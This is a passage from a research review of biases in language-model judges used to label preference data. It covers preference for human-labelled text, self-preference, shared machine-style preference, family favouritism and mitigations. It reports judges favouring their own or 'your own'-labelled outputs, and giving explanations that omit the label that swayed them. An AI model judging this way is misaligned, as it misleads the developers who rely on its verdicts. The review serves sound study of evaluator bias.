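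Developers can therefore correct for length with some confidence when they score human text against machine text, either this way or with the length penalties used in self-rewarding training. They have no equally simple correction for style, the bias the sceptics worry about most.

### When the judge knows who wrote the text

Some evidence seems to point the other way. When a prompt tells model judges who wrote each text, they favour the one attributed to a human. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories, all written by people. The prompt attributed one text in each pair to a human and the other to a language model. The study then swapped the attributions and repeated the comparison. Since the texts stayed the same, any change in the verdicts came from the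 labels.

Gemini picked the first story 83% of the time when it was labeled human and 61% of the time when it was labeled AI. GPT-4o's figures were 78% and 62%. The shifts were much smaller for answers to questions, at six points for Gemini and four for GPT-4o, and with 100 pairs they could be chance. Adding the word "expert" increased the effect on GPT-4o. When the other answer's source was "unknown", an answer gained 18 points if it was attributed to a human expert and seven if it was attributed simply to a human.

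The judges also had to give a reason for each verdict, and none of the reasons mentioned the labels. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness. A developer checking these explanations for bias would have found nothing wrong. Explanations could also fail to reveal a preference for machine style, which is easy to describe as a preference for clear writing.

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, compared how authorship labels affected 556 people and 13 models. They used passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident in 99 ways, and GPT-4's versions of them. Both people and models favoured writing attributed to a human.

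These results count against the idea that model judges favour text because an AI wrote it. They don't conflict with the choices Laurito and colleagues recorded, because those judges saw no labels. A judge can favour text labelled "human" and still prefer machine prose when nothing identifies the writer. Judges that rank preference pairs usually see no author labels, so the human reference doesn't benefit from one. A developer could add the label to offset a preference for machine style, but it would help a carelessly written reference as much as a good one.

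## Whether people also prefer the model's text

A model judge that ranks machine text above human text may be right if readers would agree with the ranking without knowing who wrote which text. Researchers have run such comparisons since at least 2020. The results depend a great deal on who wrote the human text and for what purpose, because text written quickly for an internet forum is much easier to beat than the work of a paid professional.

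### Summaries of Reddit posts

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts. The human references were the "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") summaries that people had added to their own posts. The team kept only those of 24 to 48 tokens. They collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries and used them to train the summariser with RLHF.

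Paid labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the comparisons to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. Summaries from a model ten times as large that had only imitated the references were preferred 43% of the time. Those from a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the comparisons were still preferred about 65% of the time after a correction for length. But when a model was trained further against an early reward model, labellers liked its summaries less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with their choices.

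The labellers followed OpenAI's definition of a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to somebody who reads nothing else. Posters write for people who have the whole post in front of them. In one example, a 20-year-old asks for tips before his first ever date, a beach trip. In his own summary, he calls it a "first date after 3 years in a relationship" and leaves out that he has never been on a date. The trained model's summary includes that fact and the plan to cycle there.

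References for news articles can be weaker still. On CNN/DailyMail, a standard news dataset, labellers preferred the first three sentences of the article to the human reference, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked. This makes it more likely that weak references explain part of what Fang and colleagues found, since their news references were also journalists' highlights. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) called references such as TL;DRs and headlines "usually noisy". Stiennon and colleagues did not collect a comparable set of careful human summaries because of the cost, so their model, which beat the posters' summaries, might not have beaten those of people paid to summarise well.

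### Answers researched in the same browser

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) compared their model with stronger human-written answers. They trained GPT-3 to answer questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum by searching the web in a text-only browser and quoting its sources. Human demonstrators used the same browser to answer the same kind of question, and their instructions were close to the criteria that raters later applied. The best system generated 64 answers to each question and used a reward model trained on human comparisons to pick one.

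Raters preferred the model's answer to the demonstrator's 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answer 69% of the time. For the Reddit comparison only, the team removed the model's citations and hired new raters, who got minimal instructions. Nakano and colleagues consider the comparison with demonstrators more meaningful, because many questions on the forum get only a few low-effort answers, and people go there for original, simplified explanations, which the raters weren't looking for. Reddit answers are also hard to fact-check without sources, and their style differs from the model's, so raters could guess which was which.

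Even the 56% depended heavily on selection, since the model had 64 attempts and the demonstrator had one. Raters preferred the selected answer to an unselected one from the same model 68% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, these two figures imply that an unselected answer would beat a demonstrator's only about 37% of the time. The system won more than half of its comparisons with demonstrators but was still less truthful than humans on TruthfulQA, where 75% of its answers were true.

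### Poems and literary prose

People can prefer the model's text even when the human references are strong. In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked people to tell poems by well-known poets from poems by ChatGPT. Participants were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* points out that this suggests readers could see a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Porter and Machery propose that ChatGPT's poems were simpler and easier for non-experts to understand, so readers liked them more and mistook the complexity of the human poems for a sign of AI. Readers also rated ChatGPT's poems higher for rhythm and beauty, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026).

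If simplicity explains the result, trained readers should choose differently from untrained ones. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared the two groups. They paid 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 award-winning authors. The writers had no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same brief, with 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and details of what should happen in the excerpt.

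The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of human and machine excerpts. No writer judged their own work. In a second condition, the machine excerpts came from versions of GPT-4o, each fine-tuned on the complete works of one of 30 living authors. The table shows how often readers chose the machine's excerpt.

| | Style, experts | Style, general readers | Quality, experts | Quality, general readers |
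|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | 29% | 51% | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 74% | 80% | 58% | 70% |

The second row comes directly from Chakrabarty and colleagues, and the first is calculated from their odds ratios. For experts judging the quality of prompted text, they report a ratio of 0.13 and describe it as roughly an eightfold preference for human writing. But this ratio is the odds of choosing a machine excerpt divided by the odds of choosing a human one. With only two options, those odds are inverses of each other, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds of choosing the machine excerpt. The experts therefore preferred human writing by a little under three to one.

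That is still a clear preference, but general readers leaned the other way on quality. They also agreed with one another far less than experts did. For the quality of prompted text, agreement was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One general reader's label on a pair therefore poorly predicts another's, even though the group as a whole has a measurable leaning.

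The experts seem to have objected specifically to machine style. They chose a prompted excerpt less often when an AI-text detector rated it more likely to be machine-written, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. General readers were much less sensitive to machine style. Fine-tuning removed most of the difference, and the detector flagged 3% of the fine-tuned excerpts, compared with 97% of the prompted ones.

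The models were fine-tuned with ordinary SFT on human prose, so the result also bears on how much a model can gain from human text as a training target. Readers preferred the models' excerpts to imitations by early-career writers, but the models had trained on the books of the authors being imitated. The evidence is also limited because the many readers judged only 30 excerpts from the fine-tuned models, one per author.

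Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz as independent support. More than 86,000 readers took it, and 54% preferred the machine's passages. However, the blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out that Claude had picked the human passages and that not all of them were especially good.

Experts may also have recognised the machine's text and marked it down for that reason. In experiments described in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, telling readers that AI was involved lowered their ratings of creative writing by 6.2% on average. Hiding the author's name doesn't always stop readers from recognising AI text. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), one experienced reader judged 120 introductions to research articles, half of them by Claude, and identified the author correctly 108 times.

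### Newer models against amateurs and professionals

*AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) compared published English translations of 15 recent novels in French, Polish and Japanese with translations from a pipeline built on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which revised its own drafts. The study used the opening of each novel, about 8,000 words. Fifteen avid readers each read both versions of two openings, then compared them again in passages of about 300 words. The readers could not reliably tell the human translation from the model's, so recognition can't explain the results.

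After reading whole excerpts, they preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons, which could be chance. Judging passage by passage, they preferred it in 522 of 772 comparisons, or 68%. They highlighted more than twice as much poor wording in the machine translation as in the human one. In the machine translation of a novel by Wiesław Myśliwski, a character's "legs refuse obedience" and the character's eyes "no longer come together in seeing". In the published version, the legs "won't do what they're told" and the eyes can't make out the world.

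Unlike ALMA-R's raters, these readers compared a model's translation with a professional's. All the automatic metrics wrongly scored the machine's version higher. They included COMETKiwi, which is from the same family as the metric used to choose pairs for CPO, and whose scores correlated negatively with readers' choices (−0.32). A model judge also scored the machine's version higher, but this is less surprising because the pipeline had used a modified version of the same judging method to revise its drafts. A developer who labelled these passages with any of the metrics would have rejected the human translation more often than readers did.

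In a smaller test, five native speakers compared translations of two novels into Spanish, French, Polish and Japanese. They preferred the human version for 103 of the 111 passages. The machine therefore did best when translating into English, as it had on the metrics in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

The difference was smaller for amateur fiction. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 human stories from WritingPrompts, a collection of Reddit stories, with 100 by five models. Readers who didn't know the source rated them for 11 qualities on a five-point scale. The machine stories averaged slightly higher on ten of the 11, but only the differences in authenticity and elaboration were statistically significant. For creativity, the machine stories averaged 3.27 and the human stories 3.16.

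In contrast to this near-tie, a model judge strongly preferred the machine stories. It gave every one of them full marks for creativity and five other qualities, and scored the human stories significantly lower on all 11 qualities. Among the human stories, its ratings for surprise had no correlation with readers' ratings, and even for elaboration, where agreement was highest, the rank correlation was only 0.31.

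In fact-checking, people seem to prefer the model's text. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested a model on Community Notes, where volunteers write short, sourced corrections to misleading posts on the social network X and other users rate the corrections. Over three months, the model published 1,614 notes, which Li and Bakker compared with 1,332 by volunteers. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral and left-leaning users rated the model's notes about 0.10 higher than the volunteers', while right-leaning users rated them only about 0.01 higher. Raters also more often described the model's notes as neutral in language and well sourced.

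This comparison wasn't blind, because X labels AI-written notes, but the label would more likely lower the model's ratings than raise them. Timing is a bigger complication, because where a post had both kinds of note, the volunteer's came first in 66% of cases, so the two often had different audiences. When Li and Bakker counted only users who had rated every note on a post, the model's average helpfulness score was still higher, at 0.21 against the volunteers' 0.18. Unlike the volunteers, the model also had the advantage of a filter that held back notes without enough evidence.

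Some writers prefer a model's version of their own opinions. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people wrote a paragraph giving their view and then edited an AI-generated version until they were satisfied. They preferred the AI version in 63% of 4,503 cases, and about half of those who did said it reflected their opinion better. However, they knew which paragraph was AI-generated, and their edits had made it partly their own work.

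### Familiar text at equal correctness

Human rankings aren't necessarily neutral either. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that human raters have a *typicality bias*, a preference for familiar, predictable text. They draw on psychological research suggesting that people like things they have encountered before and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

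A language model's log-probability gives a rough measure of how typical a text is. Zhang and colleagues therefore write the reward that raters assign to an answer as

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\,\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x).$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how useful the answer really is, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is a model that has only learned to predict text, and $\epsilon$ is a noise term that cancels when two answers share a prompt. If $\alpha$ is above zero, the more predictable of two equally useful answers wins more than half the time.

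To estimate $\alpha$, they used HelpSteer, in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the more predictable answer was rated more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both far too large to be due to chance. If an answer's lead in log-probability rises from one standard deviation below the average to one above it, its chance of being rated more helpful rises by 17 to 19 points, from roughly 41% to 59%. If the eardrum doctor's reply and reply A were equally correct but A was more typical by one standard deviation, raters would pick A about 59% of the time.

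However, two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. The more predictable one may also be clearer or better organised, which are good reasons to find it more helpful, and the estimate of $\alpha$ includes their effect. On four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one in 52% to 62% of pairs, but Zhang and colleagues could not hold correctness fixed there. GPT-4 labelled one of these datasets, and another mixed human and machine labels.

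The lowest rates, 52% to 56%, came from Stiennon and colleagues' own comparisons of Reddit summaries. This fits the team's report five years earlier that log-probability predicted labellers' choices no better than chance when they compared two summaries from models trained on human feedback. Tutone and colleagues found a weak preference for predictable text in stories. The strongest correlation between predictability and readers' ratings was 0.23, for effectiveness. The bias seems to be real, but its strength varies by task.

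Training can magnify even a small tilt. Putting the biased reward into the RLHF solution from the first section gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta},$$

if the base model is also the starting model. Among equally useful answers, the likely ones gain, as in Fu and colleagues' theory. With $\alpha=0.57$ and $\beta=0.1$, the exponent would be 6.7, but that figure is misleading. Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, the matching exponent is only about 1.06. The effect is still large, because whole answers differ so much in probability. A lead of one standard deviation in typicality would multiply an answer's odds by about 33. In practice, models don't always lose variety, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes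 Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some are more varied than the text they are meant to match.

Zhang and colleagues didn't separately test pairs of human and machine text. But machine text is usually more predictable, so a typicality bias would count against the human reference even if all the judges were human. Whether that would be a mistake is debatable, because if readers enjoy familiar prose more, their labels accurately reflect their taste. To learn which text is more accurate or more original, researchers would need to ask labelers that directly, preferably labelers qualified to judge.

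### When rejecting human text matches readers' choices

A rule that always rejects the human text, like the one Tsai and Chen used, matches readers' preferences only as often as readers prefer the model's text. For forum answers and posters' own summaries, it would match readers in 61% to 69% of pairs. For text by paid demonstrators who had the same tools as the model, it would match readers in 56% of pairs, barely better than labelling at random. For published literary translations into English, it would be wrong about two-thirds of the time, and for the other four languages, more than nine times in ten. Laurito and colleagues' small group of raters likewise preferred sellers' own product descriptions to GPT-4's, but preferred GPT-4's abstracts of scientific papers.

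Whether people prefer a model's literary prose depends on whose judgement the developer wants to follow. Experts and general readers disagreed about text from prompted models but agreed about text from fine-tuned ones, so a preference label based on one group or an earlier model may not hold for another group or a newer model.

Readers' preferences also vary among works of the same kind. Among the 15 novels in Ferstler and colleagues' study, the share of passages in which readers preferred the machine's translation ranged from 4% to 88%. Two readers of the same book chose the same version of the whole excerpt for only six of the 15. A developer who wants labels that reflect readers' preferences would need to use several readers for each pair and keep the pairs in which the human text won.

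## Whether judges favour their own writing, a shared machine style or better answers

A model judge might rank machine text above human text because it favours its own writing (authorship), because it favours text it finds predictable, whoever wrote it (familiarity), or because the machine text is the better answer (merit). Authorship and familiarity can make the label wrong, and they need different remedies. The three explanations also make different predictions.

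| Explanation | Judge's own text against another model's | Another model's text against a person's | Two equally good texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Own text wins | No preference | Own text wins if it is in the pair |
| Familiarity | The more predictable text wins, usually the judge's own | Model's text usually wins | The more predictable text wins |
| Merit | The better text wins | The better text wins | No preference |

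*Self-preference* means that a judge favours its own output more than the output's quality warrants. *Shared machine preference* means that many models favour machine-written text, whichever model wrote it. Familiarity can produce both, because other models' text is usually more predictable to a model than human text is, while authorship can produce only self-preference.

### Recognising one's own summaries

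The best-known evidence that judges favour their own writing comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise 2,000 news articles that already had human summaries. They then showed each model its own summary next to one by a person or another model, and asked it in separate prompts which summary was better and which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time without training for the task. All three models found their own summaries easiest to tell from the human ones, and their self-preference was also strongest against those.

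To test whether recognition causes preference, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. Training on 500 examples raised accuracy above 90%. The better a trained model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them. This relationship was roughly linear and held when the training and test articles came from different datasets. The researchers also trained control copies on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. These copies followed the same linear relationship, which the researchers take as evidence that side effects of training don't explain the link.

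The controls don't rule out another explanation. The recognition and quality prompts both present two summaries and require the answer "1" or "2". A model trained to pick its own summary, or the longer one, in response to one prompt may do the same in response to the other, in which case the two scores would move together whether or not recognition causes preference. Within individual pairs of summaries, the correlation between recognising a summary and preferring it also didn't change meaningfully as the models got better at recognition. Panickssery and colleagues describe their evidence for a causal link as initial.

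They also had no independent measure of which summary was better. Half of the human summaries came from CNN/DailyMail, whose references Stiennon and colleagues had found weak. The human summary was therefore the easiest to tell apart from the others, probably the least predictable, and often weak, so it would be expected to lose under all three explanations.

### Preferring predictable text

A model's *perplexity* on a text measures how poorly the model predicts it. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, it is

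$$\text{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\log\pi(y\mid x)\Big).$$

The perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of one half, and 4 if it gives every token a probability of one quarter. A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity because it generates text by choosing tokens to which it gives a high probability.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that judges respond to low perplexity. Using 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, they first compared eight judges' verdicts on their own answers with those votes. GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference. It agreed with voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% when they preferred the other one.

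That gap probably overstates the bias. Voters preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of these pairs and the other answer in 278. If voters picked the worse answer 5% of the time, about 100 of those 278 votes would be mistakes, and a good judge should disagree with them.

Wataoka and colleagues then grouped the pairs by how much the two answers differed in perplexity. Most of the judges chose the lower-perplexity answer more often, and four of the six open models in the main test did so more strongly than the human voters. For four of the six, the pattern was much the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. Judges could therefore be favouring their own text because it is predictable to them.

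The test left out GPT-4, the judge with the strongest bias, because OpenAI didn't provide the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. The researchers found the same tendency in Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which is some reassurance. Low perplexity can also go with strengths such as clarity, although people's votes partly account for that. Every answer in the data came from a model, so extending the result to human references is an inference. If it does extend, replacing one judge with another would do little to reduce the bias against the eardrum doctor's terse reply, which would probably be less predictable than reply A to any chat model.

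### Self-preference when the answer can be checked

Questions with a known answer show whether a judge was right to pick its own answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested 11 judges on mathematics, exam questions and programming. Each judge compared its own answers with those of seven other models. Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.90. They also picked their own answers more often, mostly because those answers were correct. On mathematics, when exactly one answer in a pair was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time.

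But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, the judge still chose its own 86% of the time. The two figures are compatible because such cases were rare. In 1,000 pairs with one correct answer each, for example, the judge's own answer might be correct in 960. It could then rightly choose its own answer 950 times and wrongly choose it 34 times, which gives roughly both percentages. A dataset labelled by this judge would therefore contain few errors of this kind.

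Some of those errors may not be caused by self-preference. A model that misunderstands a problem will also misunderstand it when judging, and might vote for any answer that makes the same mistake. Testing this requires checking how the judge treats wrong answers written by others.

### Another model's mistake as a control

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, compared a judge's preference for its own wrong answers with its preference for another model's wrong answers. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 102, and the judge answered 112, a second model 96 and a third 102. When the judge compares its own 112 with 102, it gives 112 a 60% probability of being better. Earlier studies would count the full 60% as self-preference. But when the judge compares 96 with 102, it gives 96 a 50% probability. The judge didn't write 96, so that 50%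 must have another cause, such as the judge being unable to solve the question. Only the extra ten percentage points could come from judging its own work.

In symbols, let $v(a)$ be the probability that the judge votes for an answer $a$ over the better answer. The control then measures

$$\Delta=v(a_{\text{own}})-v(a_{\text{other}}),$$

where $a_{\text{own}}$ is the judge's own inferior answer and $a_{\text{other}}$ is another model's inferior answer to the same question.

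On MMLU exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 35.5%, only 0.3 points higher than for other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with a probability of 62.0%, which was 19.3 points higher than for other models' wrong answers. Both models would have looked biased without this comparison, because each often voted for its own wrong answers.

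The results show that the control removes 89.6% of self-preference, the paper's best-known figure, and leaves 10.4%. The abstract is worded as if 89.6% were the share that survives. The figure is the average relative drop over 50 results, not counting the four on news summaries. Some drops exceed 100% because the judge favoured the other model's mistake over its own, and these partly cancel out the judges that do favour themselves. The average vote for the judge's own inferior answer was 39%, about five points above the control. About half of the results stayed statistically significant. Larger models kept more of the bias, with Llama 3.3 70B at 23 points on MMLU.

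A judge could still prefer its own answer of 112 to another model's 96 because it calculates the answer as 112, not because it recognises its own writing. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by keeping only cases in which both models had given the same wrong answer. The results were consistent with the main ones, though noisier.

They also reran the news-summary experiment, where the control reversed the finding. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summary than for another model's. This is evidence against judges favouring a summary because they wrote it, but the comparison may not have been fair. The models substituted for GPT-4 included newer ones such as DeepSeek-V3, whose inferior summaries may have been closer in quality to the ones that beat them, and GPT-5 judged which summaries were inferior.

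The control subtracts everything the judge likes about both models' answers, including any machine style they share. A judge that strongly preferred this shared style but did not favour its own answers would therefore score zero. The small preference that remains after the control shows that self-preference is weaker than earlier studies suggested, but not that model judges treat human text fairly.

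### Five judges and five writers

Laurito and colleagues' experiment can separate self-preference from shared machine preference, because each of their five models both wrote descriptions and chose between human and machine ones. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from their public data, with 21,828 valid choices, and arranged them in three five-by-five grids, one each for products, papers and films. Each cell is the share of choices in which one model, the selector, picked another's text over the human one. The analysis splits that share $y_{ij}$, for writer $i$ and selector $j$, into parts:

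$$y_{ij}=\mu+a_i+b_j+\gamma\,[i=j]+e_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average. The writer effect $a_i$ is how much a model's text appeals to every selector, and the selector effect $b_j$ is how strongly a selector favours machine text in general. The own-model term $\gamma$ applies only where a model judges its own text, and $e_{ij}$ is what remains. With a full grid, $\gamma$ is the average of the five own-model cells minus the average of the other twenty. For products, the two averages were 78.8% and 77.5%, so $\gamma$ was 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points.

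Across all three grids, the own-model term was 0.019, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.046. To test whether this could be chance, Żatuchin shuffled which selector counted as each writer's "own", and 17 of the 120 possible arrangements gave a value at least as large. The selectors' shared preference was much larger, with all five choosing GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, far more often than people did.

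The study found no own-model effect, but it could easily have missed a small one. It had a 97% chance of detecting an effect of five points and an 80% chance of detecting one of 3.4 points. Films may be an exception, with an estimated effect of 5.4 points, but the film data were noisy, partly because GPT-3.5 often failed to give a valid choice. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

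Żatuchin also has a commercial interest in the answer, which the paper discloses, as the head of Rankfor.AI, a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and sells the results. A brand can appeal to every model with a single text if models share one taste, but would need a different text for each model if each prefers its own prose. The analysis uses Laurito and colleagues' counts, which anybody can check.

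The same method gave a different result, an own-model term of 0.148, on data from Tan and colleagues (2024), in which models answered questions using one retrieved passage and one machine-written passage. But a passage that a model writes to help answer a question repeats the answer the model would give without it, so the model may favour the passage because it agrees with that answer, not because of its prose. Product descriptions avoid this problem because the human and machine versions describe the same item.

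### When both answers are equally good

If judges prefer their own answers only because those answers are better, the preference should vanish when the answers are equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro give marks out of ten to 20 other models' answers to 100 prompts. The team treated two answers as equal if their average marks were within 0.25 of each other. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones by other models, and a choice counted only if the judge made it again when the two answers were shown in the opposite order. As a baseline, the team measured how often the judge consistently picked a given answer when other models had written both.

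LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74% of equal pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' and three showed almost no preference. Four of the nine rarely made the same choice when the order of the answers was swapped, even between two other models' answers, so their negative scores are weak evidence of how they judge their own answers. The other five still show that not all model judges favour their own answers.

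The positive scores are harder to interpret. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, twice the margin for calling two answers equal, so many of the "equal" pairs may have had a better and a worse answer, though human experts agreed with the equal or unequal label in 79.8% of a set of deliberately difficult cases. The baseline also doesn't account for what Żatuchin calls the writer effect. If every judge likes LongCat's style, LongCat will pick itself more often than it picks a random competitor, even if it doesn't recognise its own writing. The baseline can't remove a style preference that favours the judge's own style, although Yang and colleagues say it removes general preferences for style.

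### Labels that say "your own"

A more direct test of authorship is to change the author label shown to the judge. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this, and also removed writing style as a cue by having models select sentences instead of writing them. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then rated the selections on a seven-point scale for qualities such as originality and coherence.

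Without labels, seven of the ten models rated their own selections higher on average, with the largest gap, 1.09 points, for Kimi K2.6. But nearly all the judges rated Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers accounted for selection quality and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, the average preference for a model's own selections was 0.003 points.

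This changed when the researchers told each judge that a selection was either "your own selection" or from "another language model", regardless of where it came from. The "your own" label added 0.43 points on average, and all ten judges gave higher ratings under it. Most judges both raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as another model's. The actual source of the selection had no detectable effect.

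In a second test on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the scores for feasibility, so it doesn't simply raise every score. Panickssery and colleagues had found a similar effect in 2024 on one of two sets of news summaries, where swapping the labels reversed GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's preferences. Swapping them made no clear difference on the other set.

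These results show that a judge can favour work because it is "its own", but only when something identifies it as such. Chae and colleagues also regard the unlabelled results as evidence against familiarity as an explanation, because each model's selections followed a recognisable pattern that should have been familiar to it. That argument is weaker, since familiarity concerns how predictable the wording is, and every selection used the same ready-made sentences.

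### Relatives and preference leakage

A judge may also favour models from its own family. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected human ratings of 5,364 answers by nine models and had the same nine models rate them. They estimated how much a judge's score rises when the answer is its own or comes from the same family, after accounting for the human rating and the judge's general leniency. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured both their own answers and those of other models in their families. Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low.

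Human ratings are a better measure of quality than another model's scores, but these ratings were noisy. Agreement between raters, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If the ratings miss some real differences in quality, the analysis will count those differences as bias.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) excludes self-preference by never letting a judge score its own output. According to Żatuchin's summary, judges from four families of open models still scored other models from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 points higher. Laurito and colleagues' data showed no such effect, but the data included only one pair of related models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which is too few to rule it out.

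Models can also become related through training data. If developers train a small model on answers written by GPT-4, it picks up some of GPT-4's habits, and GPT-4 may then favour it when acting as judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) call this *preference leakage*. According to Żatuchin's summary, they found that judges favoured related models, including those related through training data. In preference training, developers often use one strong model for several jobs, which may include writing the SFT data, supplying candidate answers and labelling the pairs. Every answer in such a pipeline except the human reference could be related to the judge.

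### What a rejected human text would mean

Authorship can't explain why Laurito and colleagues' models preferred one another's product descriptions about as strongly as their own. If authorship were the main cause, the label on a rejected human text would be doubtful only when the judge, or perhaps a related model, had written the competing answer. The bias could then matter a good deal in self-rewarding training if developers added human references to the pairs, because the judge would always be comparing its own answer with a person's. Switching to an unrelated judge would solve most of the problem.

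If judges favour familiar wording, they would mislabel pairs whichever model did the judging. Human texts with the least predictable wording would lose most often, even when they were as good as the competing answer. Fang and colleagues' results fit this prediction, since judges most consistently rejected the human summaries that shared the fewest words with the machine's. Training on pairs mislabelled in this way would teach the model to avoid unusual wording.

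If a judge prefers the model output because it is better, the label is right and the pair is useful for training. The evidence for this explanation is strongest on tasks with checkable answers, where strong judges make few mistakes. For other text, the only evidence that the output is better is that people agree with the judge. People agreed for most of the Reddit summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' study, but not for product descriptions or published literary translations.

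When the judge and the writer are unrelated, the main possible reasons for the judge's preference are therefore that the model's text is more familiar or that it is better, and both could apply in the same dataset. To separate them directly, researchers could collect human texts that readers rate as equal to a model's and check whether judges reject the less predictable ones more often.

### Hiding authorship and adjusting the judge

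The simplest remedy is to leave out author labels. Most pipelines already do this, but some methods use prompts that identify the text a model is revising or scoring as its own. Chae and colleagues' results suggest that this wording alone inflates the scores.

Hiding authorship in the text itself is harder. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), Żatuchin reports that rewriting both answers in one style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. A developer could rewrite the human reference and the model output in the same way for the judge, so that it compares mostly content, and keep the originals for training. That might suit medical answers such as the eardrum doctor's, provided that the rewriting model didn't add or drop any advice. It would make little sense for fiction or literary translation, where much of the quality is in the wording.

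Yang and colleagues instruct the judge to pick a winner separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that wins on most of these wins overall. They report that this reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average among strongly biased judges. A judge that generally favours machine prose could still favour it on all five criteria, since text that seems clearer may also seem more logical.

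Evidence is mixed on whether judges favour their own wrong answers less when they reason before giving a verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose these answers less often when they reasoned first, and that models trained for long reasoning did so least often. Roytburg and colleagues retested ordinary step-by-step reasoning with their control and found no consistent benefit. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-14B's excess vote for its own wrong answers rose from −2.8 points without reasoning to 18.4 points with it.

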